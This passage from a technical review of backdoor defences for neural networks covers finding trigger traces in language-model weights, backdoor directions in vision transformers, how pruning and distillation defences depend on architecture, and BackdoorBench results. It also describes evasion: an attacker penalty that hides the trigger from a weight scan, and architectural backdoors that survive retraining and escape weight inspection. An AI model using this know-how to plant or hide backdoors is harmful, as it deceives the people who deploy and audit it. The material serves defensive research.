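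The experiment also tests redundancy better than concentration, because none of the five strategies is designed to locate the backdoor. Removing half of a model's attention heads at random gives a backdoor that needs all of five particular heads about a 3% chance of surviving. A backdoor that needs only one of those five, no matter which, has about a 97% chance. Both occupy five heads, so they are equally concentrated, but the second would appear more spread out.

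### A trigger that can be read from the weights

A trace of the trigger can be easy to find in weights that the backdoor doesn't need. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The poisoned examples began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and taught the model to agree with whatever answer the user suggested. The auditor never runs the suspect model, but has its base model and several clean fine-tunes of that base.

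The method takes the difference ΔW between the suspect's weights and a clean reference, and asks which token that difference affects most:

score(k) = average over matrices of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the vector that token k typically presents to the layer, which the auditor measures on the base model. Raw scores are a poor guide, because any fine-tuning of the same base changes the response to some tokens more than others. For two unrelated clean models, the scores correlated at 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own scores in pairs of clean models:

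z(k) = (score(k) − clean mean for k) / (clean standard deviation for k)

If "ledger" scores 3.0 against a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its z-score is 5. A token that scores 6.0 against a clean mean of 5.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a z-score of only 0.4.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in two kinds of model, the word-like token with the highest z-score in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was a piece of the trigger. The auditor learns far more here than a defender usually can about an image trigger, because the auditor has a trusted base model to subtract and a finite vocabulary to rank.

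Khilar then restored every scanned weight to its base value, and the ASR was still 97%. The scan had found a correlate of the trigger in weights that were not necessary for the backdoor. The early layers could still matter, because the scan covers only the matrices that receive a layer's input, and only in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Wider resets showed that the backdoor depended on roughly the first eight layers together. No four adjacent layers were necessary, and stopping the backdoor in three models required resetting 7, 9 and 15 layers. B and C show the same redundancy on a small scale.

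The trace and the backdoor can also exist without each other. In one model, the scan still ranked the trigger first after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor. When an attacker added the score to the training objective as a penalty, the ASR stayed at 100%, but the method failed to identify the trigger in any of eight models. The trigger still ranked first at one or another of the places scanned, though not in the combined ranking, so some trace remained.

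Knowing the trigger token did help with removal. When Khilar removed its direction from the weights of layers 0 to 5, the average ASR over 17 models fell from 100% to 14%, whereas an epoch of clean fine-tuning left it at 99%. Removing a random token's direction lowered it to 65%, so part of the effect was not specific to the trigger. On six triggers, deleting the recovered token from the prompt worked about as well as editing the weights, with an average ASR of 5% compared with 10%. The edit may therefore work by keeping the token's signal out of the early layers, and the result gives little evidence about which later units turn that signal into agreement. All these results come from one artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters.

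### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Khilar compares the reset result with an earlier finding about facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the layer where a language model seems to store a fact is also the best place to change it. They located 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by causal tracing. In one example the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 92.3%. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers that to 0.1%. The experimenter then copies the undisturbed activations of a few adjacent layers into the noisy run and measures how much of the probability returns:

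tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 46.2%, the effect is 0.5, and those layers seem to carry much of the information.

Hase and colleagues then edited individual layers to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with this method, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there.

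In that test, the edits succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held up with other editing methods and other goals, where success varied more. Of these goals, erasing a fact is the closest to removing a backdoor. Across all the combinations of method and goal, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

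Hase and colleagues suggest that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others have stored. Editing shows where an intervention changes the output, which may differ from where tracing finds the information. They warn that a successful edit may therefore be no evidence of where information is located, yet treating a pruning mask as showing a backdoor's location relies on that inference. Their work concerns facts rather than backdoors, and changing a layer's weights differs from deleting a unit, but deletion is also an intervention, and D shows how it can succeed in the wrong place.

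### Directions instead of units

A backdoor might also be easy to locate, but not in any single unit. A transformer can represent a feature as a direction, a particular combination of many embedding dimensions, so no one dimension has to stand for it. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for such a direction with full knowledge of the trigger. For each layer they averaged the difference that the trigger makes to the activations:

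r = average over images of (activation with trigger − activation without)

They then removed the direction from every matrix that writes to the embedding dimensions. With r̂ for the direction scaled to length 1,

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

In two dimensions, let the trigger's direction be (0.6, 0.8) and let an ordinary feature have the direction (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to it. A triggered image that contributes two units of the first and one of the second gives

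2 · (0.6, 0.8) + 1 · (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0)

Removing the component along the trigger's direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is exactly the ordinary feature. Deleting the second dimension instead leaves (2.0, 0), which reduces the trigger only from 2 to 1.2 and increases the ordinary feature from 1 to 1.6. This happens because each dimension carries part of both features, even though the features' directions are orthogonal.

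Karayalçin and colleagues tested 33 backdoored models from BackdoorBench, all of them ViT-B/16. The results before and after removing the direction, in per cent, were:

| Images | Models | ASR | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 → 0.3 | 2.3 → 84.6 | 95.4 → 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 → 15.9 | 2.6 → 51.4 | 78.6 → 78.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 56.4 | 70.7 → 70.4 |

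The one failure was the Blended attack on CIFAR-100. For every other attack the ASR fell below 5%.

They also tested whether adding r could activate the backdoor, which a pruning mask cannot test. Adding r to the activations of clean images at one layer sent 93.7% of them to the target class on average. Subtracting it from those of triggered images restored the true class for 53.8%. The direction is therefore more than a correlate of the behaviour, because it can switch it on as well as off.

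Karayalçin and colleagues raise the possibility that in the later layers r may still partly represent the target class instead of the trigger, so subtracting it might simply prevent the model from choosing that class. This didn't happen on CIFAR-10, where losing one class in ten would lower accuracy by nearly ten points and the actual drop was 1.5. With 100 or 200 classes, losing the target class entirely would lower accuracy by less than a point, so the small drops on the other two datasets don't rule it out.

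The location of the trigger's signal changes with depth in the network. A Blended picture looks different in every patch of the image, so the early layers have to detect different pieces at different positions. Later layers combine these pieces in the class token, an extra token that the model uses for its prediction. WaNet's warping leaves a small disturbance that the model can detect in each patch separately, and its signal reaches the class token earlier. SSBA also uses a faint trigger, and its signal reached the class token around layers 5 and 6 on all three datasets.

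A backdoor direction can leave traces that are detectable without the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues compared the early layers' output weights with the final classifier's weights for each class, and looked for a class with unusually strong alignment. This exposed WaNet and BPP backdoors, gave borderline results for SSBA and failed for Trojan patches. Their main removal method still requires the trigger. Other repairs remove directions from language models.

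### What a pruning mask shows

If the attack success rate falls after pruning, then removing the masked units together stopped the tested trigger in this network, with a measurable loss of clean accuracy. This doesn't show that every masked unit mattered, that no other set would have worked, or that the masked units mapped the trigger to the target class.

A researcher who has the trigger can run three more checks. The first is to delete the same number of random units from the same layers, since general damage can also lower the ASR. The second is to restore the deleted units one at a time. In the toy layer without A, B and C, restoring A changes nothing, while restoring either B or C brings the backdoor back. The third is to copy the units' activations from a triggered image into the network's run on a clean image. Copying B and C raises the target class's score from 4 to 8 and makes the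 network predict that class, while copying A or D has no effect.

These checks all require the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. A recovered pattern is an uncertain substitute because it can act through partly different neurons from the real trigger, as it did in one of Wang and colleagues' Trojan models.

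## What each method assumes about the architecture

Researchers designed most of the repair methods above for convolutional networks with BatchNorm layers and ReLU activations. Some steps fail without those components, while others work in a transformer unchanged or only need to be applied to a different unit of the network. The formulas show which steps make sense on a given architecture, but only experiments can show whether they remove the backdoor.

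### BatchNorm can cancel a perturbation

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) perturbs a unit by multiplying its weights and its bias by numbers close to 1. If BatchNorm follows the unit, this can have no effect at all. Let x = w·h + b be a channel's value before normalisation, and multiply both w and b by 1 + ε. Every x in the batch becomes (1 + ε)x, so the batch's mean μ and standard deviation σ grow by the same factor, which drops out:

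γ · ((1 + ε)x − (1 + ε)μ) / ((1 + ε)σ) + β = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Giving the bias a factor of its own doesn't help. The bias adds the same amount to every x and therefore to μ, and subtracting μ removes it. (BatchNorm also adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is very slightly inexact.)

Suppose a channel has the values 9, 1, 3 and 3 on a batch of four images, with γ = 1 and β = 0. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3.

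| Channel output after BatchNorm | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 1.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Weights and bias up 40%, statistics from the batch | 1.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Weights and bias up 40%, stored statistics | 2.87 | −0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| γ up 40%, either kind of statistics | 2.33 | −1.40 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

The cancellation would also stop ANP from learning its mask. If halving a channel's weights leaves the output unchanged, lowering that channel's mask value doesn't reduce the loss, so every value stays at 1. Wu and Wang therefore perturb and mask γ and β, which act after the normalisation. This requires almost no extra work, because BatchNorm already has one γ and one β per channel.

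After training, a network normally uses stored averages for μ and σ. Perturbing the weights doesn't change these averages, so a defender who keeps them frozen during the search could perturb the weights after all. The effect differs slightly from perturbing γ, because scaling the weights multiplies the channel's values, while scaling γ multiplies their distance from the stored mean. The two results differ by the constant ε · γμ/σ, which in the example is 0.4 × 4/3, or 0.53, for every image.

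FT-SAM and the first stage of adversarial weight masking (AWM) largely avoid the problem because they perturb each weight separately. This can change which pattern a filter responds to, whereas BatchNorm cancels only changes in the filter's overall strength.

Magnitude-based pruning (MNP) has a related difficulty. It uses a filter's norm to judge whether the filter is suspicious, but when the network normalises with batch statistics, doubling all of a filter's weights doubles its norm without changing the network's behaviour. Two networks that behave identically can therefore get different scores. The norm is informative only if training has kept the filters on a comparable scale, for example through weight decay.

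### LayerNorm puts the scale somewhere else

LayerNorm computes μ and σ over the features of one token, so it cancels only changes that all of those features share. Scaling one feature out of 768 by 40% hardly changes μ or σ unless that feature is far larger than the rest, so most of the perturbation remains after normalization.

In the usual vision transformer, LayerNorm also comes before the MLP, not between a neuron's weights and its activation function. An MLP neuron computes

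output = activation(w · LayerNorm(token) + b)

Multiplying w by 1 + δ changes the neuron's output directly, so ANP's original form, with one δ and one ξ per neuron, should work here.

If a defender applied the BatchNorm version of ANP to LayerNorm unchanged, it would search for suspicious embedding dimensions instead of suspicious neurons. The code would run without an error, because LayerNorm also has a γ and a β. But each LayerNorm γ belongs to one embedding dimension, and changing it alters that dimension's input to all 3,072 neurons in the following MLP. A poor result would therefore be little evidence against the idea behind ANP.

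Applying ANP to MLP neurons also requires a larger mask. ViT-B/16 has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons, almost eight times the number of units in ResNet-18, so learning the mask may take more clean images.

### Channel Lipschitzness and normalisation

Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) scores a channel by the largest singular value of its filter. In a network with BatchNorm, the raw filter would be misleading, because the normalisation rescales whatever the filter produces. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* therefore treats a convolution and the BatchNorm after it as one linear layer. Since BatchNorm multiplies the channel by γ/σ, the score becomes

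score = (|γ|/σ) · largest singular value of W

For example, two channels might both have γ = 1. Channel A has a largest singular value of 0.5 and a stored σ of 0.1, and channel B has 2.0 for both. The combined score is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for A and 2.0/2.0 = 1 for B, so A amplifies small differences, even though B's largest singular value is four times as large.

CLP can compute its scores without any images because the model stores σ. If the network computed σ from each new batch, the scores would change with the batch.

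LayerNorm computes a new σ for every token, so there is no fixed value to combine with the weights. This matters little for MLP neurons, because CLP compares units only within a layer and every neuron in an MLP receives the same normalised token. Dividing by that token's σ scales all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. The defender can multiply each of a neuron's weights by the LayerNorm γ for the matching embedding dimension and use the length of the resulting vector as the neuron's score.

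CLP applies slightly more cleanly to MLPs than to the convolutions it was originally applied to. The exact matrix of a convolution is slow to compute, so CLP reshapes each filter into a small matrix whose singular value only approximates that of the exact one. An MLP neuron is already a vector and needs no reshaping.

Vision transformers weaken the theory behind the score more than they weaken the ranking. In the original argument, multiplying the singular values of all earlier layers gives an upper limit on how much a channel can amplify a change in the image. ReLU doesn't raise this limit because its Lipschitz constant is 1. GELU, the smooth activation function in most vision transformers, raises it only slightly because its slope is at most about 1.13. But LayerNorm can greatly amplify differences when a token's features are almost equal, because it then divides by a number close to zero.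 With a stabilising constant of 10⁻⁶ added to the variance, the limit for a single LayerNorm is 1,000 times its learned scale γ. Multiplied over a dozen layers, the limit becomes too large to be a useful measure of how sensitive a neuron is to the image.

Attention heads are harder to score. The transformations that produce V and pass it on form a matrix whose largest singular value measures how strongly the head transmits information from the tokens it attends to. But Q and K determine which tokens those are. A head that switches its attention to a patch containing the trigger could therefore have an ordinary singular value, in which case CLP would give it an ordinary score.

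### What deleting a unit removes

Units vary greatly in size between architectures. The table counts the weights that produce each unit's output and the weights applied to that output, excluding biases, for ViT-B/16 and for a channel between the last two convolutions of ResNet-18.

| Unit | How many there are | Weights tied to each | What deletion removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel in ResNet-18 | 512 in that layer | 9,216 | One feature detector, at every image position |
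| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 1,536 | One feature detector, for every token |
| Attention head | 144 | 196,608 | One way of moving information between tokens |
| Embedding dimension | 768 | 110,592 | One of the 768 numbers that every layer reads and writes |

An MLP neuron is the closest match to a convolutional channel, since both apply the same detector at every position. An attention head has 128 times as many weights as a neuron, so if only a small part of the head serves the backdoor, deleting all of it also removes a lot of useful computation. A mask over heads has only 144 values, which are easy to learn from a few clean images, but the pruning is coarse because each value controls a whole head.

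Deleting an embedding dimension also changes the remaining dimensions, because LayerNorm then recomputes μ and σ. Suppose a token has four features, 9, 1, 3 and 3. LayerNorm turns them into 1.67, −1.00, −0.33 and −0.33. If the defender sets the first feature to 0, the others become −0.58, 0.96 and 0.96, so the last two change sign although the defender didn't touch them. In a token with 768 features the effect is usually much smaller, but it can still be large if the deleted dimension has unusually high values. A defender can reduce the damage by replacing the dimension with its average on clean images instead of zero.

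Residual connections limit the effect of any of these deletions, because a block's input bypasses the deleted unit. Suppose earlier blocks have put a trigger signal of 1.2 into a channel and the last block adds 0.8. Deleting the last block's contribution lowers the signal from 2.0 to 1.2, which may still be enough to produce the target class.

The architecture matters for Fine-Pruning because the method prunes only the last convolutional layer. The speech recogniser that Liu and colleagues repaired was an AlexNet, a plain chain of five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. All information must pass through the last convolutional layer, so deleting a channel there cuts off its feature. In a residual network, the same information can bypass that layer through the shortcut.

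In a transformer such as ViT-B/16, a token's final representation is its starting value plus 24 additions, two from each layer. Deleting a neuron in the ninth layer removes its part of one addition, but later layers can still use everything that earlier layers added. This fits Khilar's finding that no four adjacent layers of a small language model were necessary for the backdoor.

Masking a dimension after the addition instead of before it removes the backdoor signal from every source at once, including the shortcut, but also removes any clean features that use the same dimension. Pruning inside several blocks together does less damage to clean features, but the defender then has to find all the relevant units.

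### Dormant units and smooth activation functions

The dormant units that Fine-Pruning deletes output exactly zero in a ReLU network. With GELU they usually don't. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, which gives small negative outputs for moderately negative inputs:

| Input | ReLU output | GELU output | ReLU gradient | GELU gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
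| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | 0 | −0.0005 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.09 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.001 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 1.08 |

Ranking units by mean activation then goes wrong in two ways. Units whose inputs lie around −0.75 have the lowest means, so they rank before units that are almost completely silent. A unit that outputs 0.17 on half of the clean images and −0.17 on the other half has a mean of zero, although it is never silent.

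Using the mean absolute activation fixes both problems, but it doesn't restore the sharp line between dormant and active, so the defender has to decide how small an activation counts as dormant.

Smooth activations also help the defender. The GELU gradient is rarely exactly zero, so fine-tuning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) can change dormant units that they could not change with ReLU, though only weakly when the units' inputs are very negative. A transformer may therefore need the pruning step less, regardless of how well pruning works on it.

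ANP depends less on ReLU. Wu and Wang describe a dormant neuron as one with an output close to zero, which a neuron with GELU can also have, and the search needs only a perturbation that changes the output. In the worked example for ANP, the perturbation raised a unit's total from −0.1 to 0.34. With ReLU the output rises from 0 to 0.34, and with GELU it rises from −0.05 to 0.22.

An attention head has no activation function at its output and no natural inactive state. Its attention weights always add up to 1, so it has to read from some token even when none is useful. A defender could rank heads by the size of what they add to the tokens, but a head may score low because it reads small vectors, even if the clean task needs it.

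Many recent language models use gated MLPs, which complicates the picture again. Each neuron multiplies two values, one of which passes through a smooth activation function and acts as a gate:

output = activation(g · token) · (u · token)

The neuron's output is close to zero if either g or u is. A defender can treat g and u as one unit, but multiplying both by 1 + δ multiplies the output by roughly (1 + δ)². A perturbation budget of 40% then allows the output to almost double, so a budget chosen for ordinary neurons is too large here.

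### Activation maps without an image grid

NAD compares activation maps from the teacher and the student, each with one value per image position. Li and colleagues compute one map after each of the three groups of residual blocks in their network. The method assumes that activations are arranged by position and that the positions are the same in both networks.

A vision transformer can meet these conditions. ViT-B/16 divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Summing the squares of each patch's 768 embedding values gives a 14 × 14 map, with the embedding dimensions taking the place of channels.

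The class token is difficult to handle because it has no position in the image, but the model makes its prediction from it. Karayalçin and colleagues found that trigger signals collect there in the later layers, so leaving it out of the map would exclude the part of those layers where the backdoor is easiest to influence. Including it, however, can let it dominate the map. If every patch has the value 1 and the class token has the value 100, then after normalisation the class token has the value 0.99 and each patch about 0.01, so the loss hardly responds to the patches. A separate loss term for the class token would avoid this but add another setting to choose.

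The defender also has to decide which layers to match. In a typical residual network, the image grid shrinks from one group of blocks to the next, which gives obvious places to compute a map. All 12 layers of ViT-B/16 have the same grid, so grid size doesn't help with the choice.

Matching the transformer's attention weights, which record how much information each token takes from every other token, would be a different method. A model with 197 tokens (including the class token), 12 heads and 12 layers has about 5.6 million attention weights per image. Matching heads one by one might also keep the student close to the backdoored model, as channel-by-channel matching seems to have done in Li and colleagues' tests.

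For text, the map becomes a list with one value per token. Prompts can vary in length, but teacher and student must process the same prompt and split it into the same tokens. If two image models have different grids, the defender can resize one map, as ARGD does when it compares layers. Resizing a list of token values makes much less sense, because neighbouring tokens don't vary smoothly in the way that neighbouring image patches often do.

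BCU matches only the output probabilities and uses no maps, so the teacher and student need the same classes but can otherwise differ. Its other step, replacing part of the student's weights with random numbers, depends on the architecture. Pang and colleagues chose what share of the weights to replace in each block of ResNet-18, and a defender would have to choose new shares for a transformer.

### Narrow layers

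Pruning works best if the backdoor uses units that the network doesn't need for its normal task. A layer with plenty of spare units makes this possible, but in a narrow layer the backdoor may have to use some of the same units as the normal task.

Suppose the clean task needs two features, P and Q, and each clean image contains one of them. In a layer with three units, the network can represent P with the first unit, Q with the second and the trigger with the third. Deleting the third unit then removes the backdoor without removing P or Q.

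With only two units, the trigger has to share them with P and Q. The network might represent P as (1, 0), Q as (0, 1) and the trigger as (0.7, 0.7), and choose the target class when the sum of the two units exceeds 1.2. Clean images give a sum of 1 and triggered images 1.4, so only triggered images activate the backdoor. Deleting either unit lowers the triggered sum to 0.7 and stops the backdoor, but it also removes the representation of P or Q, so a defender who monitors clean accuracy would restore the unit.

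Li and colleagues speculated that such mixing was why Fine-Pruning did badly in their tests, where it left the ASR of BadNets at 99.73%, but they did not test this explanation. Their network, WRN-16-1, has only 64 channels in its last convolutional layer, compared with 512 in ResNet-18. The shortcut around the last layer could also be a cause, although ResNet-18 has one too, and Fine-Pruning cut the ASR of BadNets on that network to 5.34% in Wu and Wang's tests.

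Narrow layers also make pruning coarser. Deleting one channel out of 64 removes 1.6% of the layer, while deleting one out of 512 removes 0.2%. A defender who stops after a fixed loss of accuracy therefore has fewer stopping points to choose from.

A defender can mask individual weights instead of whole units, as AWM does. In the two-unit example, the defender could keep P and Q for the other classes but weaken their connections to the target class until the triggered total falls below 1.2. This requires learning many more mask values from the same clean images. Retraining methods such as FT-SAM don't require the defender to choose units.

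The relevant width of a transformer depends on which units are counted. All 12 layers share the same 768 embedding dimensions, so features are likely to overlap there. MLP neurons are far more numerous, and each layer has its own. If a backdoor does occupy separate units in a transformer, they are more likely to be MLP neurons than embedding dimensions. A wide layer makes this separation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an attacker who controls training can still make the backdoor share units with the clean task, as Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attacker did.

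### Backdoors in the computation graph

All these methods assume that the backdoor is in the weights. An attacker can also put it in the architecture, meaning the code or computation graph that defines how the network combines its inputs and weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of attack. The altered network contains an extra component, with no learned weights, that detects a trigger in the input and then adds a large signal to an intermediate layer, which disrupts the prediction.

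The later layers still process this signal with trained weights, so the backdoor may not survive training. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that with some versions of the component, training could adjust the weights to cancel the signal. ANP can't mask the component itself, because ANP's mask multiplies weights and the component has none.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their architectural backdoor with BadNets and with Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors, using VGG-11, a plain convolutional network. The attacker trained the models on CIFAR-10, then the defender replaced all the weights with random ones and retrained on a dataset of faces. The retrained BadNets and handcrafted models were no more sensitive to the trigger than a model that had never had a backdoor. In the network with the altered architecture, the trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of chance.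 Any wrong answer counts as a success for this attack, so its effect is measured by lost accuracy instead of ASR.

Ordinary fine-tuning to adapt a German traffic-sign model to Belgian signs removed the handcrafted backdoor after one epoch and gradually weakened the BadNets backdoor, but the architectural backdoor persisted.

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, extended the attack to arbitrary triggers and chosen target classes. They also showed that an architectural backdoor can be certain to survive training. In their example, the altered network computes

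output = (1 − d(input)) · f(input; θ)

where f is the ordinary network with weights θ, and d is 1 if the trigger is present and almost always 0 otherwise. When d is 1, every output is zero whatever the weights are, so fine-tuning, distillation and even training from scratch leave the backdoor in place.

Langford and colleagues trained 12 types of architectural backdoor on CIFAR-10, and all 12 had an attack success rate of 100% with no loss of clean accuracy. When they fixed the random numbers used in training, the learned weights were bit-for-bit identical to those of a network without the backdoor, so a defender who examines only the weights cannot detect it.

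*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), cites Langford and colleagues for a test in which an architectural backdoor kept an attack success rate of 96.2% after the model's owner reset all the weights and retrained on clean ImageNet data, while a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. The 2024 text of Langford and colleagues' study gives neither number and describes no retraining on ImageNet. The figures may come from the 2025 conference version, but until someone confirms this, Bober-Irizar and colleagues' retraining experiment is the safer evidence. It supports the same conclusion, since the architectural backdoor survived retraining and BadNets did not.

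The survey also describes another result from the same study imprecisely. Childress and colleagues write that only 37% of "professional reviewers" noticed an inserted component. The participants were 11 people from one university department, five of them undergraduates. They had two minutes per model, knew that it might contain a backdoor, and found the backdoor in about 37% of the inspections of backdoored models. They also suspected 40% of the clean models. The sample is small, as Langford and colleagues acknowledge, but the result suggests that a quick look at the code is not a reliable check.

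Nobody seems to know how common such backdoors are in practice. According to Childress and colleagues, a scanner from the security company Protect AI has flagged publicly shared models whose graphs contain branches resembling architectural backdoors. No public analysis has shown that these branches can be triggered.

Defences have to act on the graph or its inputs. Langford and colleagues propose a "weight sandbox", which adds a small trainable layer before the model and another after it. The first layer changes the image slightly, so the attacker's trigger no longer matches the pattern the hidden component detects. They report that this disrupts the backdoors with little loss of accuracy but only partly disables them. The component is still there, and a different trigger, unknown to the attacker, would activate it.

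A defender who has a trusted definition of the same architecture may find it simpler to load the weights into that definition and discard the supplied code. Langford and colleagues did the reverse, putting the weights of a clean ResNet-18 into altered architectures, and accuracy stayed at about 93% in most cases. The hidden component has no weights of its own, so moving the weights back to a clean architecture should work equally well. This removes only what was in the graph, so a second backdoor in the weights would remain and need one of the other repairs.

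## Tests across image architectures

Fine-Pruning's results against BadNets backdoors on CIFAR-10 differed widely between two studies that used different networks. In Li, Lyu and colleagues' tests of Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), it left an ASR of 99.73% on the narrow WRN-16-1. In Wu and Wang's tests of Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), it left an ASR of 5.34% on ResNet-18. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspected that Fine-Pruning failed because their network had too few channels in its last convolutional layer.

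The two experiments differed in more than width. Li, Lyu and colleagues used 2,500 clean images and Wu and Wang only 500, which should have favoured the narrow network. The narrow network was also less accurate to begin with, at 85.65% compared with about 94%. Two other groups have since tested Fine-Pruning against BadNets on 18-layer residual networks:

| Experiment | Network | Clean images | ASR after Fine-Pruning |
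|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lyu and colleagues | WRN-16-1 | 2,500 | 99.73 |
| Lin and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 2,500 | 57.13 |
| Li, Jiang and Yi | ResNet18 | 500 | 25.31 |
| Wu and Wang | ResNet-18 | 500 | 5.34 |

The last three networks are nearly the same, yet their results span 52 points, more than half the gap between the first row and the last. How much each group pruned and fine-tuned probably matters a good deal. Lin and colleagues' model lost almost no clean accuracy in the repair, while Li, Jiang and Yi's lost 11 points of clean accuracy but also more of its backdoor. Isolating the effect of architecture requires one group to run the same procedure on several networks.

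### Networks that a method cannot run on

BackdoorBench does this. The first edition, from 2022, paired eight attacks with nine defences on five convolutional networks. The 2024 edition kept only one of the five and added three others, including a vision transformer. Wu and colleagues deliberately used a basic training recipe, and the clean accuracy of the networks without a backdoor varied widely:

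| Network | Edition | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | both (2022 figures) | 93.90 | 57.28 |
| VGG-19 without BatchNorm | 2022 | 91.38 | 46.13 |
| DenseNet-161 | 2022 | 86.82 | 51.73 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 2022 | 84.44 | 38.78 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 2022 | 64.69 | 41.08 |
| VGG19-BN | 2024 | 92.09 | 44.94 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 2024 | 92.40 | 66.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2024 | 96.56 | 76.98 |

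Some methods have no result on some networks. *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, omits ANP on VGG-19 because one of ANP's developers said it does not suit networks without BatchNorm. The formula in Wu and Wang's paper needs only weights and biases, so the problem may come from the version for networks with BatchNorm, which perturbs γ and β. In the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues say that ANP does not suit networks without BatchNorm, and nor do EP and BNP, two pruning methods that compare the distributions of units' activations. All three need information from BatchNorm layers, which ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16 do not have.

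The supplement also contains a rare comparison in which only the normalisation layers changed. DBD, a defence that trains a new model on the poisoned data, was unstable on VGG-19 without BatchNorm but stable on the same network with it. Wu and colleagues do not know why BatchNorm made this difference.

The missing results also complicate any average over the benchmark, because an average for the vision transformer may cover a different set of defences from an average for PreAct-ResNet18. Twelve attacks, 16 defences, five poisoning ratios, four datasets and four networks make 15,360 combinations, and the 2024 edition reports 11,492. Leaving out ANP, EP and BNP on two networks would account for 1,440 of the 3,868 missing results.

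### How the results change with the network

Changing from one convolutional network to another made little difference to the benchmark's overall results. Wu and colleagues plotted every pair of attack and defence for PreAct-ResNet18 and for VGG-19, and drew the same conclusions from both. This is some evidence that defences carry over, although single methods can still perform very differently on two networks when the overall pattern is similar.

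NAD is one method whose results varied with the architecture. On DenseNet-161, the attack success rate of BadNets after NAD kept rising as the attacker poisoned more of the training data, but on VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large it rose at first and then fell.

The rise and fall also occurs on PreAct-ResNet18 with several defences that rely on fine-tuning. To look for the cause, Wu and colleagues studied plain fine-tuning against a clean-label attack. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean set correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network much more. They offer this only as a possible reason, because other things also change with the poisoning ratio.

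If the explanation is right, an architecture can affect NAD just through how well it fits the clean set. EfficientNet-B3, with 64.69% accuracy on CIFAR-10, might then be easy to repair because it was poorly trained, and better training could remove that advantage.

Curves of different shapes also make a comparison at a single poisoning ratio unreliable. Suppose that a defence leaves these ASRs on two made-up networks:

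| Share of training data poisoned | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Network B | 50 | 80 | 20 |

The defence appears to suit network A when tested at 5% and network B when tested at 10%.

### Backdoors of unequal strength

Before any repair, the same attack can produce a strong backdoor in one network and a weak one in another. Wu and colleagues compared five attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny. Blended worked about equally well on all three, and BadNets worked especially well on VGG19-BN. SSBA, WaNet and BPP, whose triggers vary with the image, were generally weaker on VGG19-BN than on the other two.

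They then measured how strongly single units respond to triggered images, with a score called the backdoor activation ratio:

1. Run an equal number of clean and triggered images through the network.
2. For each unit, pick the k images that activate it most, and calculate what share of them carry the trigger.
3. Take the highest share among the units of a layer as that layer's score.

The scores were steady on the two networks with residual connections. On VGG19-BN, which has none, they varied a lot and were sometimes low even in the last layers. Wu and colleagues suggest that residual connections may amplify the backdoor's activations. That could make pruning easier on residual networks, since pruning needs units that stand out.

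However, only one of the three networks lacks residual connections, so another feature of VGG19-BN could be the cause. The scores also followed the ASRs closely, so a low score may just mean that the attack failed. Taking the highest share in a layer also tends to give wider layers higher scores. With k = 10, a unit that doesn't respond to the trigger has about a 1.1% chance that nine or more of its top ten images are triggered. In a layer of 512 such units, about five would reach that level by chance, giving the layer a score of at least 0.9 even without a backdoor.

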